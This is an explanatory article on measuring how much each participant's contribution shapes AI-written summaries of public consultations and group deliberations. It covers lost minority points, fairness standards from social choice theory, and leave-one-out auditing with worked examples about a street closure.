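# Measuring Each Participant's Influence on AI-Written Group Summaries

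## What an AI group summary is and what it means to influence one

An AI group summary is a text that a language model writes on behalf of many people, using what they wrote or said. A government department may want one to learn what 50,000 consultation replies contain, and a small assembly may want one to find wording that its members can accept. A contribution is whatever a single participant submits, such as an opinion, a comment or a critique of an earlier draft. The aggregator is the AI system that turns the contributions into a summary, including its prompt and any step that chooses between drafts.

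Governments already act on such summaries. Consult, a tool that the British government built, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours. Horton (2025) reported in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that the review informed the decision to abolish the regulator, Ofwat. Departments can join a waitlist for the tool ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027, according to the government's notice *Consult* (2026).

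### Reports of views and statements meant to win agreement

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the tools by task. The tools it classes as "sense-making" analyse large amounts of text and typically produce a report of the views held. They would suit a consultation like France's Grand Débat of 2019, which drew 1.9 million submissions online. "Facilitation" tools help a group discuss and look for common ground. Some of these, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, write a statement meant to win the group's agreement.

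A report is good if it gives someone who has not read the contributions a correct picture of them, including the disagreements. Leaving out an objection is therefore a defect. A statement is good if the participants accept it, and it may have to leave out an objection to gain their acceptance. Whether that is fair to the objector is a separate question.

### One contribution on its way to the summary

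Suppose a council asks residents whether to close Mill Street to cars. Dora supports the closure but points out that ambulances use the street to reach the clinic and will need a way through. Her comment could be lost at any of several steps before it reaches the AI-written summary.

Collecting contributions leaves some people out before an AI summarizes anything. Respondents to consultations generally select themselves, as the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges, so the share of responses that make a point is not an estimate of the share of the public that would make it. If Dora speaks at a meeting or writes in another language, a transcription or translation tool may process her words first, and any error it makes changes her contribution before the aggregator receives it.

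Then someone filters out spam, duplicates and bots, which can reverse a consultation's apparent result. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper account of a University of Edinburgh study of Britain's 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department had identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans. Without the filter, the consultation would have appeared to show the opposite of what its genuine respondents thought. But filters also make mistakes. If this one had wrongly flagged one genuine response in fifty (an invented rate, for illustration), it would have removed the responses of nearly 600 real people, and no later step could have restored them.

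Grouping turns Dora's comment into an instance of a theme. The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, works roughly as follows. Several runs of a language model each go through all the responses, in shuffled order and in batches, and list the themes they find. Another stage merges similar themes. After a human review of the list, a set of models decides which themes each response mentions, and a theme counts only if most of the models agree. At the merging stage, Dora's point could disappear into a broader theme like "concerns about traffic". The designers anticipated this to some degree, and CAT also extracts rare themes with high policy relevance, which they call "golden insights".

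In a blind test on 11 consultation questions, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had found, or 75%, with rates ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. Two people drawing up such lists would also differ, so not every miss is an error. The figure rose to 90% in live use, but those reviewers had started from CAT's own list, which makes agreement easier. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) measured missing themes more directly for Consult. Officials checked the tool's work on 70,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits and marked 4.5% of them, about 3,200, as making a substantive point that no theme on the list covered. This low rate is reassuring evidence that no common theme was missing, as the evaluators concluded, but it is less reassuring for people with uncommon points.

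Human analysts also miss points at this stage, often more than CAT, which at least processes every response. The Department for Transport's own guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If one respondent in 500 mentions ambulances, a random sample of 200 misses the point with probability (1 − 1/500)^200, or about 67%.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest summarising very large groups in layers. With 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, the aggregator writes a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Dora's remark would have to survive three rounds of compression. If each round had a 50% chance of keeping it, it would reach the final statement one time in eight. But participants can inspect the statement at every level, so Dora could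 at least find out which round dropped her remark.

The next step is drafting, and systems designed to find agreement also choose among drafts. A model might write 32 candidate statements. A second model then predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. If none of the 32 mentions ambulances, the winner won't either. If the second model predicts Dora's preferences badly, the vote counted as hers will be wrong, and Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English. The winner also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the model predicts agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, and draft A scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 among five people while draft B scores 5 with everyone. A rule that maximises the average score picks A (5.8 against 5), while one that maximises the lowest score picks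 B (5 against 1).

Last, people edit the AI's output. CAT's reviewers may delete themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective", and their recorded reasons for deletion include that a theme was irrelevant or too specific. A theme about ambulance access on one street could be deleted as too specific. Consult's policy teams can also add, edit or remove themes. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes Canada's industry department describing a looser arrangement, in which staff paraphrased some of the AI output for the published report and copied some of it directly.

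People editing a summary can also restore a lost point, and official accounts rely on this. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), on pilots of a similar tool in local planning authorities, stresses that the tool does not replace officers' expertise. How much editors can restore depends on the hours they have. For the water review, Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that experts spent 22 hours checking. In the disability benefits evaluation, the median check of one response took 19 seconds. At that pace, and if 22 hours is the total, the water review's experts could have checked about 4,200 of the 50,000 responses.

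### Coverage, influence and endorsement

Suppose five people answered the council. Amir, Beth and Carl all want the closure because it would make the walk to school safer. Dora wants it too and raises the ambulances. Emil, who keeps a shop, is against it. The aggregator produces this:

"Residents support closing Mill Street because it would make the walk to school safer. They ask that ambulances keep a route to the clinic. One shopkeeper fears losing 'half my Saturday trade'."

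Coverage is how closely the summary's content matches a contribution, whoever caused the match. Influence is how much the summary would have differed if that contribution had been absent or different. Endorsement is how strongly the participant says they agree with the summary.

| Participant | Coverage | Influence | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | High | Almost none | High |
| Dora | High | High | High |
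| Emil | High | Some | Low |

The summary includes Amir's point, but it would include it without his comment because Beth and Carl made the same point. Only Dora made hers, and removing her comment would remove the second sentence. Emil is the only participant quoted verbatim, yet he rejects the summary because it opens with "Residents support", as though he were not a resident.

If Emil's objection had only led the model to write "most residents" instead of "residents", he would have had influence with almost no coverage. Ambulance access is such a common worry about street closures that a language model might mention it without Dora's comment. In that case her comment would have high coverage but no influence, and nobody could tell by comparing it with the summary.

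Coverage, influence and endorsement therefore need different evidence. Checking coverage only requires comparing texts. Influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so testing it requires running the aggregator again on altered input. Establishing endorsement requires asking the participants. Researchers sometimes use a model to predict their answers instead, but predicting that Emil will agree doesn't establish that he does.

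### Comparing texts by their embeddings

With thousands of contributions nobody can judge coverage by eye, and the usual shortcut is the embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, which a trained model computes in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One can picture each text as an arrow from a common origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

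cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose Dora's comment is (3, 4) and the sentence about ambulances is (4, 3). The top line is 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the sentence about the shopkeeper is (4, −3), the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. A simple coverage score for Dora is her highest similarity with any sentence in the summary, here 0.96.

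The similarity score can be misleading. An embedding model may well place "Close Mill Street" and "do not close Mill Street" close together because they share a subject and most of their words, so a high score can mean a shared topic but opposite opinions. Tessler and colleagues add that common ground often consists of a new framing that resembles nobody's original opinion. The choice of embedding model also matters. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, found that official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of the same length, but the difference was statistically significant with only some embedding models.

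An alternative is to ask a language model whether two texts make the same point. The Department for Transport's team did this to match themes, after testing the model against labelled examples. The model scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches. It also makes mistakes, but the team could estimate how many.

### Why an accurate summary can still leave people out

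If we delete the sentence about ambulances from the Mill Street summary, the rest still reads well, and a fact-checker would pass it because every claim traces back to something a resident wrote. The fact-checker starts from each sentence of the summary and looks for a contribution that supports it, and so would miss Dora's comment, which no longer supports any sentence. To notice the omission, one has to start from each contribution and look for a sentence that reflects it.

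High approval doesn't guarantee a good summary either. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that optimises for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. For example, everyone can agree that Mill Street should be safe and pleasant. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that every act of compression determines what is visible and what disappears. She asks for summaries that people can trace back to the underlying evidence and contest.

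### Two kinds of minority

Two partly overlapping groups of participants are most at risk of being left out of a summary. A stance minority consists of those who take the less common side of a question. A semantic minority consists of those whose content or reasoning is rare, whichever side they take.

In a version of the Mill Street example with 100 residents, 30 oppose the closure, all because of lost trade. Of the 70 who support it, 69 cite the walk to school and one, Dora, makes her remark about ambulances. The 30 opponents are a stance minority, though the reason they give is common. Dora sides with the majority on the closure, but she is a semantic minority of one because no one else mentioned ambulances. A summary reporting that 70% are in favour for safety reasons and 30% fear for trade represents the stance minority accurately but omits Dora's remark.

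In some settings losing Dora is the worse failure. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive on a proposed rule. The substance of the unique arguments matters more under the law. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle such comments in federal jobs, add that headline counts may hide the few comments with information that could improve the rule.

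A test that works for one kind of minority can miss the other. When Incubator for AI checked whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes, it excluded themes that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, because a small change in the count of a rare theme can move it many places. This is sensible for a ranking, but it means the check would include the thirty shopkeepers' allies and leave out Dora, at 1%. Changing the voting rule has a similar limit. It can give the thirty more weight in the choice among drafts, but it doesn't help Dora unless one of the drafts mentions the ambulances.

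## What would count as fair influence

Suppose a test shows that removing Emil's comment changes one word of the Mill Street summary. Judging whether that is too little or too much influence requires a standard for how much he should have. The rival standards disagree most about small minorities, so it helps to try each on two cases. In the first, Emil is alone against four neighbours who want the street closed. In the second, 5,000 residents reply to the council, and 100 of them (2%) are disabled people who need a car to drop them off at their door.

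Anyone who builds an aggregator chooses a standard, knowingly or not. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that explicit aggregation tools, such as voting rules, each enforce a certain account of representation. Most of these accounts set standards for endorsement, meaning how much people would agree with the result. A summary can meet such a standard even if nobody's contribution changed the text.

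### Equal weight, or priority for the least satisfied

Equal weight per person is the most familiar standard. The political scientist James Fishkin describes political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation as three democratic goals that are hard to achieve together. Tessler and colleagues, who build on his work, define political equality as counting everyone's voice or vote equally.

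One way to do this is to score each draft by people's average agreement with it. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to predict each participant's agreement with a draft. They then combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

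W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, u_i is person i's agreement, and α sets how heavily inequality counts against a draft. With α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. At α = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean is used instead. As α grows, low scores dominate. At α = 10, a score of 2 adds about 79,000 times as much to the sum as a score of 7, because each score enters as u^(−9). As α goes to infinity, only the lowest score matters. This case is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off member.

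Suppose three people would score draft A at 7, 7 and 2, and draft B at 5, 5 and 4.

| α | Draft A | Draft B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.33 | 4.67 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4.61 | 4.64 | B |
| 2 | 3.82 | 4.62 | B |
| ∞ (lowest score) | 2 | 4 | B |

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) defends the lowest-score rule by arguing that a consensus statement should be agreeable to everyone. Tessler and colleagues doubt the whole family of rules because it assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's. They add that people might benefit from exaggerating. For example, if the third person wrote so vehemently that the model predicted a 1 for draft A and a 7 for draft B, averaging would favor B instead of A, by a total of 17 points to 15. The choice of α may matter less in practice, since Bakker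 and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's ratings when they changed it.

Averaging gives Emil some protection, because a draft under which he loses four points can win only if his neighbours gain more than one point each. But averaging gives the disabled residents almost no protection. If each of them loses four points, the other 4,900 people can outweigh the loss by gaining 0.08 of a point each, which nobody would notice.

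The lowest-score rule gives Emil something close to a veto. Among 5,000 people, however, every draft will probably get the lowest possible score from somebody. All the drafts then tie, and the rule no longer protects the disabled residents or anyone else.

### Rankings and near-identical drafts

Voting rules that use rankings don't need to compare strengths of preference. But a language model that writes many drafts from the same comments will produce some that are nearly identical, and these can split the vote.

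Suppose 60 of 100 residents favour closing Mill Street, 40 oppose it, and each votes for one draft. With one draft on each side, the closure draft wins by 60 to 40. If the model writes two closure drafts that differ only in wording, and supporters split evenly between them, the opposing draft wins with 40 votes to 30 for each closure draft.

A voting rule that is independent of clones prevents this. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the condition in 1987. Two drafts are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. Deleting one of them must not change the winner, unless the deleted draft had won, in which case its clone must win. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes that the condition is failed by both plurality, the one-vote rule in the example, and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it, as does the Schulze method, which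 picks the winner in the Habermas Machine's simulated election.

Real drafts are rarely exact clones, because somebody will usually rank a third draft between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that with four or more candidates, both rules can then fail, however few voters do this. But the paper also found encouraging evidence in real rankings, drawn from Scottish elections, figure skating contests, and 2,581 groups of five people who had each ranked four AI-written statements. Overall, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner.

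Independence of clones does not stop a majority from overruling a minority. The Schulze method elects any draft that beats every other draft head to head, so three of the five neighbours are enough to overrule Emil. The method still treats all five ballots equally. If the vote is four to one, deleting any single ballot leaves the winner unchanged, so a test based on removal would show no influence for anyone.

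The condition can hurt a minority. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that writes 99 neutral drafts and one draft that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the 99 count as one, and the insulting draft wins with only a slight majority.

### Power in proportion to a group's size

Chooi and colleagues would instead give every group veto power that grows with its size, an idea they take from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share s of the participants can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the available drafts to it. The drafts that no group can block form the "proportional veto core". If the insulted minority is 2% of the participants, it can block the insulting draft because its members prefer 99% of the drafts to it, which is above the 98% threshold.

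A simple procedure finds an unblocked draft. The system draws participants at random, and each strikes out the remaining draft they like least, until one is left. The number of drafts needed depends on how exact the guarantee should be, not on the size of the population. In simulations with ChatGPT-generated preferences, this procedure worked well, while the Schulze method sometimes chose drafts that groups had strong grounds to block.

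With 32 drafts, Emil's 20% share would let him block his six least favourite. The disabled residents could block none, because a 2% group gets its first veto only when there are at least 51 drafts. Like any voting rule, a veto can't add a point that no draft mentions.

Participants might also misreport their rankings to gain power. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies several kinds of blocking rights, but it assumes that voters are truthful and leaves the effect of strategic voting to future work.

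A lottery is another way to share power in proportion to group size. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes one in which no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to whichever statements it chose. Emil's share would be a fifth and the disabled residents' share a fiftieth. But if the council publishes only one statement, a one-in-fifty chance is of little use to the residents.

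In a report of views, group size can instead determine how much coverage each group gets. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a score that adds up how well a summary matches each cluster of similar contributions. The clusters can count equally or in proportion to their size. With five clusters, leaving out the disabled residents would lower the score by up to a fifth under equal weights, but only a fiftieth under proportional ones.

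### A guaranteed place for large, cohesive groups

A summary can use several statements to represent people with different views. Under a standard called justified representation, if a summary contains k statements for n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar preferences deserves a statement that represents it. With five statements for 5,000 residents, the threshold is 1,000 people. The disabled residents would be guaranteed a statement only if there were at least 50. In the group of five, Emil would be guaranteed one if the summary had five statements. If it had only one, the threshold would be the whole group, and he would be guaranteed nothing.

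*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) strengthens this standard and presents a process that meets it. The process assigns each participant to one statement, with nearly the same number of people assigned to each. The summary fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and all rate their own assigned statement below that level. If even one member of such a group rates their assigned statement at or above that level, the group's objection fails, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound.

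The process runs in k rounds. In each round, a model looks for a bloc of n/k people and a statement for which the lowest rating anyone in the bloc would give is as high as possible. The process then matches those people to the statement, removes them, and starts the next round with the rest.

This works because a large, cohesive group is still complete at the start of the round in which its first member leaves, so the model could have written the statement the group wanted. It would have written a different one only if everyone matched to it rated it at least as highly as the group's least enthusiastic member would have rated the statement the group wanted. The member who left was therefore satisfied, and the group has no complaint.

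This guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those that no participant thought of. But it assumes that the model always writes the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions on 100 Americans' views on abortion. The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

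The researchers then generated five statements from those people's answers and showed them to 100 new participants. They assigned 20 participants to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The number was nearly as high, at 78, for five statements that GPT-4o wrote directly, without the rounds. None of the raters had contributed to the text, so these high ratings came from people who had no influence on it.

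In a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how prediction errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be off by up to one point, the guarantee covers a group only if its members would rate another statement more than two points above their assigned ones. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the support that the best possible ones would, a group must also be a quarter larger to be protected. These limits depend on the worst error. A low average error doesn't establish them, because a model could predict most residents' ratings well and still predict those of disabled residents badly.

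Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length satisfy ordinary justified representation but mislead the reader about the balance of opinion. The stronger standard gives the majority nine tenths of the words. In a 500-word report, Emil would get 100 words and the disabled residents would get ten. That is just enough to say "Disabled residents need to be dropped off at their door", without giving a reason.

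Their system, PROSE, outperformed four simpler methods on patients' drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. However, the researchers couldn't ask the patients or residents to rate the results, so they used a more elaborate GPT-4o prompt to predict their ratings. These predictions correlated only weakly with the ones PROSE relied on, so at least one set must be inaccurate. Even by the more elaborate predictions, between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements the researchers checked revealed a group that PROSE had failed to represent.

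### Auditing the questions put to experts

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) uses justified representation to audit choices that people or models have already made. It covers deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue and puts questions to experts. Participants propose far more questions than there is time for, so a moderator chooses among them. The data came from 12 sessions, eight on reforming American democracy and four from forums on AI that Meta sponsored.

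The audit estimates how well a question serves a participant by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of that question and the participant's own. A participant's score for the whole selection is their highest score for any question in it. For each proposed question, the audit then looks for the largest group that the question would serve better than the selection does, meaning that every member's score for the question is higher than any member's score for the selection. The result is the size of that group divided by n/k. Justified representation holds if the result is below 1, and lower is better.

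In one session with 57 participants and eight questions, a group of about seven people was large enough to deserve a question. The largest group with a complaint about the moderator's selection had six members, or 0.84 of that size. The best possible selection from the participants' own questions reduced the largest such group to three members, or 0.42.

| Who or what chose the questions | Sessions below 1 (of 12) | Range of results |
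|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average) | 0 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
| Moderator | 6 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| GPT-4o, writing new questions (average of 100 attempts) | 9 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 12 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| Best selection of participants' questions | 12 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

The moderators' worst result came from a session with 293 participants. A single question would have served about 60 of them better than the moderators' selection did, and a group of 27 was large enough to deserve a question. A random selection would have done better on average.

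The best selection of participants' own questions equalled or beat GPT-4o's best attempt in nine of the 12 sessions, so it is too early to conclude that a model should write the questions. De and colleagues also note that using people's own questions may help with trust and transparency. Moderators may also have chosen questions for good reasons that the score doesn't measure, such as whether they were clear or experts could answer them.

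The audit measures coverage, not influence, and the researchers could not ask the participants whether they felt represented. The best selections stayed below 1 when scored with two other embedding models, so the findings do not depend on the choice of model, at least for those selections. But passing the audit means little for a very small minority. In the session with 293 people, even the best selection left a group of seven with a complaint, and 2% of the participants would have been only six people.

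### Reasons instead of head counts

On the deliberative view, an argument's weight should depend on how good it is, however many people make it. Zaghouani describes deliberation as an exchange of reasons aimed at mutual justification and learning, which goes beyond adding up preferences. The same paper reports an objection by the critic Volpe that systems optimised for consensus may work against deliberation, because Jürgen Habermas, the theorist after whom the Habermas Machine is named, did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

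Tessler and colleagues quote Habermas's principle of inclusion, that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". The key condition is relevance. The disabled residents' need to be dropped off would deserve the same place in the summary whether 100 people mentioned it or one did. Emil could rightly change the whole result if he showed that closing Mill Street would push traffic past the school. If he only repeated that he was against it, he would deserve little influence, even in a group of five. American rulemaking law similarly puts the substance of comments ahead of their number.

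The difficulty is who decides which reasons are good. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine's design set this question aside and put aggregating opinions fairly ahead of judging their substance. If a model judged the reasons, its biases would affect whose arguments counted. Tessler and colleagues also warn that attempts to improve the quality of a debate can unfairly silence minority views.

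Zaghouani would leave the final say to people. Participants could challenge any passage that misrepresented them, and those from small clusters could make more challenges. The disabled residents would get about five per round, compared with 3.8 for a cluster with 60% of the participants. This would help people whose reasons the summary had distorted, but somebody would still have to judge the challenges.

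On this view, equal influence would be a mistake. Dora should change the summary a good deal because only she thought of the ambulances, but the thousandth resident to mention the walk to school should barely affect it.

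## Leaving one participant out and running the summary again

A council needs to know how much Dora's comment changed the Mill Street summary, whichever standard of fairness it prefers. The most direct way to find out is to delete the comment, run the aggregator again and compare the two summaries.

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the contributions and A for the aggregator. Then S = A(x₁, …, xₙ) is the summary of everything, and S₋ᵢ is the summary that the aggregator writes when it gets every contribution except person i's. The leave-one-out influence of person i is

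Iᵢ = D(S, S₋ᵢ)

where D is some measure of how far apart two summaries are. Leave-group-out influence has the same form, except that the auditor removes all contributions from a group G at once and compares S with S₋G.

### From deleted data points to deleted comments

Statisticians developed this method to find data points that distort an estimate. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a way to judge how much each point contributes to a fitted regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace leave-one-out influence to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), where it is called case deletion diagnostics. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example with points along the line y = 2x and one stray point at x = 5 and y = 1.2, where the line would give 10. The stray point tilts the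 fitted line so much that the line predicts all the points badly.

A large influence is a warning sign in that setting, but it may be appropriate in a group summary, as with Dora, who was the only participant to think of the ambulances. In group summaries, an influence of zero is often more worrying than a large one.

Machine learning researchers later applied the idea to training data. They train a model with and without a given example and compare the two versions' errors on a test question. Doing this for n examples takes n + 1 trainings, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that for some of the largest models, no one outside industry can afford even one. Removing a contribution from a group summary is much easier and takes only another run, because the contribution is part of the prompt and the model has already been trained. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries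 via Shapley Values*, kept the model fixed and had it summarise different subsets of Amazon product reviews.

The auditor has to delete Dora's comment before the first step that uses it. If the auditor deletes it after the tool has listed the themes but before the drafting step, "ambulance access" is still on the list and can still reach the summary. If the aggregator chooses between drafts by predicted votes, the auditor also has to delete Dora's predicted vote. Her influence is harder to remove when the process has several rounds. Amir and Beth may have written their critiques in reply to a draft that Dora had already changed, and no rerun can recover what they would have written otherwise. The test then misses that part of her influence.

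### What to measure

The choice of D that takes the least compute is the distance between embeddings, 1 − cos(S, S₋ᵢ). It works on any topic, but a single number for a whole summary mixes changes in meaning with changes in wording and length. If removing Emil's comment only changed "most residents" to "residents", the distance would probably be tiny.

A related method doesn't need a second summary. The auditor keeps the original text Y and asks how much less likely the model would be to write it without person i's contribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score as

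sᵢ = log p(Y | all contributions) − log p(Y | all except i)

If the text becomes 20 times less likely without Dora's comment, her score is log 20, or about 3. This method avoids the randomness of writing a new text, but it doesn't show what the aggregator would have written without her comment. It also requires the model's word-by-word probabilities, which closed frontier models do not expose (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026, *Cited but Unused*).

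Movement along a stance axis is easier to interpret because it has a direction as well as a size. Someone scores each summary from −1 (keep Mill Street open to cars) to +1 (close it), and the auditor subtracts one score from the other. A language model can do the scoring, and there is some evidence that it does about as well as a person. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compared a model with individual human raters on 40 statements, using the average of three other raters' scores as the target. The model came closer in 36 of 160 comparisons, the human came closer in 10, and the rest were ties. However, a summary that reports both sides may be harder to score than a single statement.

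A stance score would miss Dora, since a sentence about ambulances needn't make the summary more or less favourable to the closure. To register her influence, the auditor can list the claims in each summary and count those gained or lost. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, use a formula for comparing lists of themes that works equally well for claims:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

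K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of claims in the two summaries, and M is the number that match. The Mill Street summary makes three claims, about the walk to school, the ambulances and the shopkeeper's trade. If removing Dora's comment removes only the claim about ambulances, K₂ and M are both 2 and the churn is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The list of lost claims is more useful than the churn, because it shows what she contributed. But a claim count would probably miss a change from "most residents" to "residents", which a careful stance score might catch. An audit meant to protect both stance minorities and semantic minorities therefore needs both measures.

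The last option is to show participants both summaries and ask for ratings. If Dora gives 6 out of 7 to the summary with her comment and 4 to the one without it, her comment was worth two points to her. Unlike a comparison of the texts, ratings show whether a change matters to participants, but they are expensive. Ratings of a single summary show how well it covers people's opinions, but not how much any one person influenced it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), for example, compared how well summaries represented people who saw their own opinion as a minority view with how well they represented everyone else. To measure influence, researchers also need a summary that leaves the person out, as in an experiment that secretly omitted some participants' opinions.

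### Equal weights can produce unequal shifts

A difference between people's shifts does not by itself show that the aggregator is unfair. In an invented example, Amir, Beth, Carl and Dora are at +1 on the stance axis, Emil is at −1, and the aggregator takes a plain average. The summary then sits at (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

Without Emil, the average is 1, so removing him moves the summary by 0.4. Without Amir, it is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so removing him moves it by 0.1. Both have a weight of one fifth, but Emil's shift is four times as large as Amir's because Emil is further from the others.

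The auditor can recover the weights by taking this distance into account. If person i has weight w, the summary is a mixture of their position and the average m of the others:

S = w xᵢ + (1 − w) m

Without person i, the summary is simply m. Subtracting gives S − m = w(xᵢ − m), so

w = (S − m) / (xᵢ − m)

For Emil this is (0.6 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.2, and for Amir it is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

The same calculation can expose an aggregator that really is unfair. Suppose it gave Emil a weight of 0.05 and divided the rest equally among his neighbours. The summary would score 0.9, and removing him would move it by 0.1. Amir causes the same shift under plain averaging, where he has his full share of the weight. But Emil's score is two points from the others' average, so a shift of 0.1 means he has only a quarter of the weight he should have. When weights are unequal, m has to be the score of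 the summary without the person, because the plain average of the others may differ from it.

Weights are hard to recover for people whose positions are close to the average of the others. If Dora were at 0.5, the average of the other four, removing her would not change the summary, whatever her weight was. Measurement error also has a larger effect at short distances. An error of 0.05 in the shift becomes an error of 0.025 in Emil's weight but 0.1 in Amir's, half its true value.

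The recovered weight is best understood as a comparison with averaging, since a language model doesn't just average participants' positions. A model that wrote up the majority's position would put the summary at +1 with or without Emil, so his recovered weight would be 0. For Amir, the formula would give 0/0, because his position is the same as that of the summary without him.

### How much summaries vary when nothing has changed

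An aggregator run twice on identical input will usually produce two different summaries. The size of this difference is the noise floor, and a single comparison can't reliably detect an influence below it.

Turning down the model's randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which used a model to extract legal issues from court judgments, reports that identical calls can yield different outputs even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the least random setting. Outputs vary more on open-ended tasks than on factual ones. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked the model DeepSeek the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. The cosine similarity between answers averaged 0.664 over all questions but was 0.921 for factual questions such as the paper's publication reference.

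Bagal and colleagues measured the noise floor for a task much like summarising a consultation. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked it three questions, such as what the customers' main problems were, ten times each. When the model worked directly from the records, the average churn between two runs was 0.765. If every answer listed five themes, only about 1.2 of them would match. Splitting the records into ten batches and combining the results, much as a layered summary would, didn't help, with a churn of 0.841. Using a stored list of themes, with a record of which comments belonged to each, reduced the churn to 0.104.

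Removing Dora's comment produced a churn of 0.2 in the example above. With a noise floor of 0.765, the auditor couldn't distinguish that change from noise in a single comparison. A stored list of themes would make her influence easier to detect, but only if the auditor draws up a new list without her comment, which may bring back much of the noise. Stability also isn't a sign of fairness. Bagal and colleagues stress that a system can repeat the same wrong answer. An aggregator that ignored Dora every time, for example, would look perfectly stable.

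### How many runs a test needs

The remedy for noise is to run the aggregator many times with the contribution and many times without it, and compare the averages. Suppose that stance scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of s. With r runs in each condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/r). If the auditor wants the shift d to be at least three standard errors, the number of runs per condition must be

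r ≥ 18s² / d²

If s is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, Emil's shift of 0.4 requires 0.72/0.16 = 4.5 runs per condition, rounded up to 5. Amir's shift of 0.1 requires 72. The same runs with everyone included can serve as the comparison for every participant, so testing all five people at 72 runs per condition takes 432 runs instead of 720.

These run counts are minimums. An auditor who reports only shifts above three standard errors will miss a true shift of exactly that size about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time takes roughly twice as many runs, or 147 per condition for Amir.

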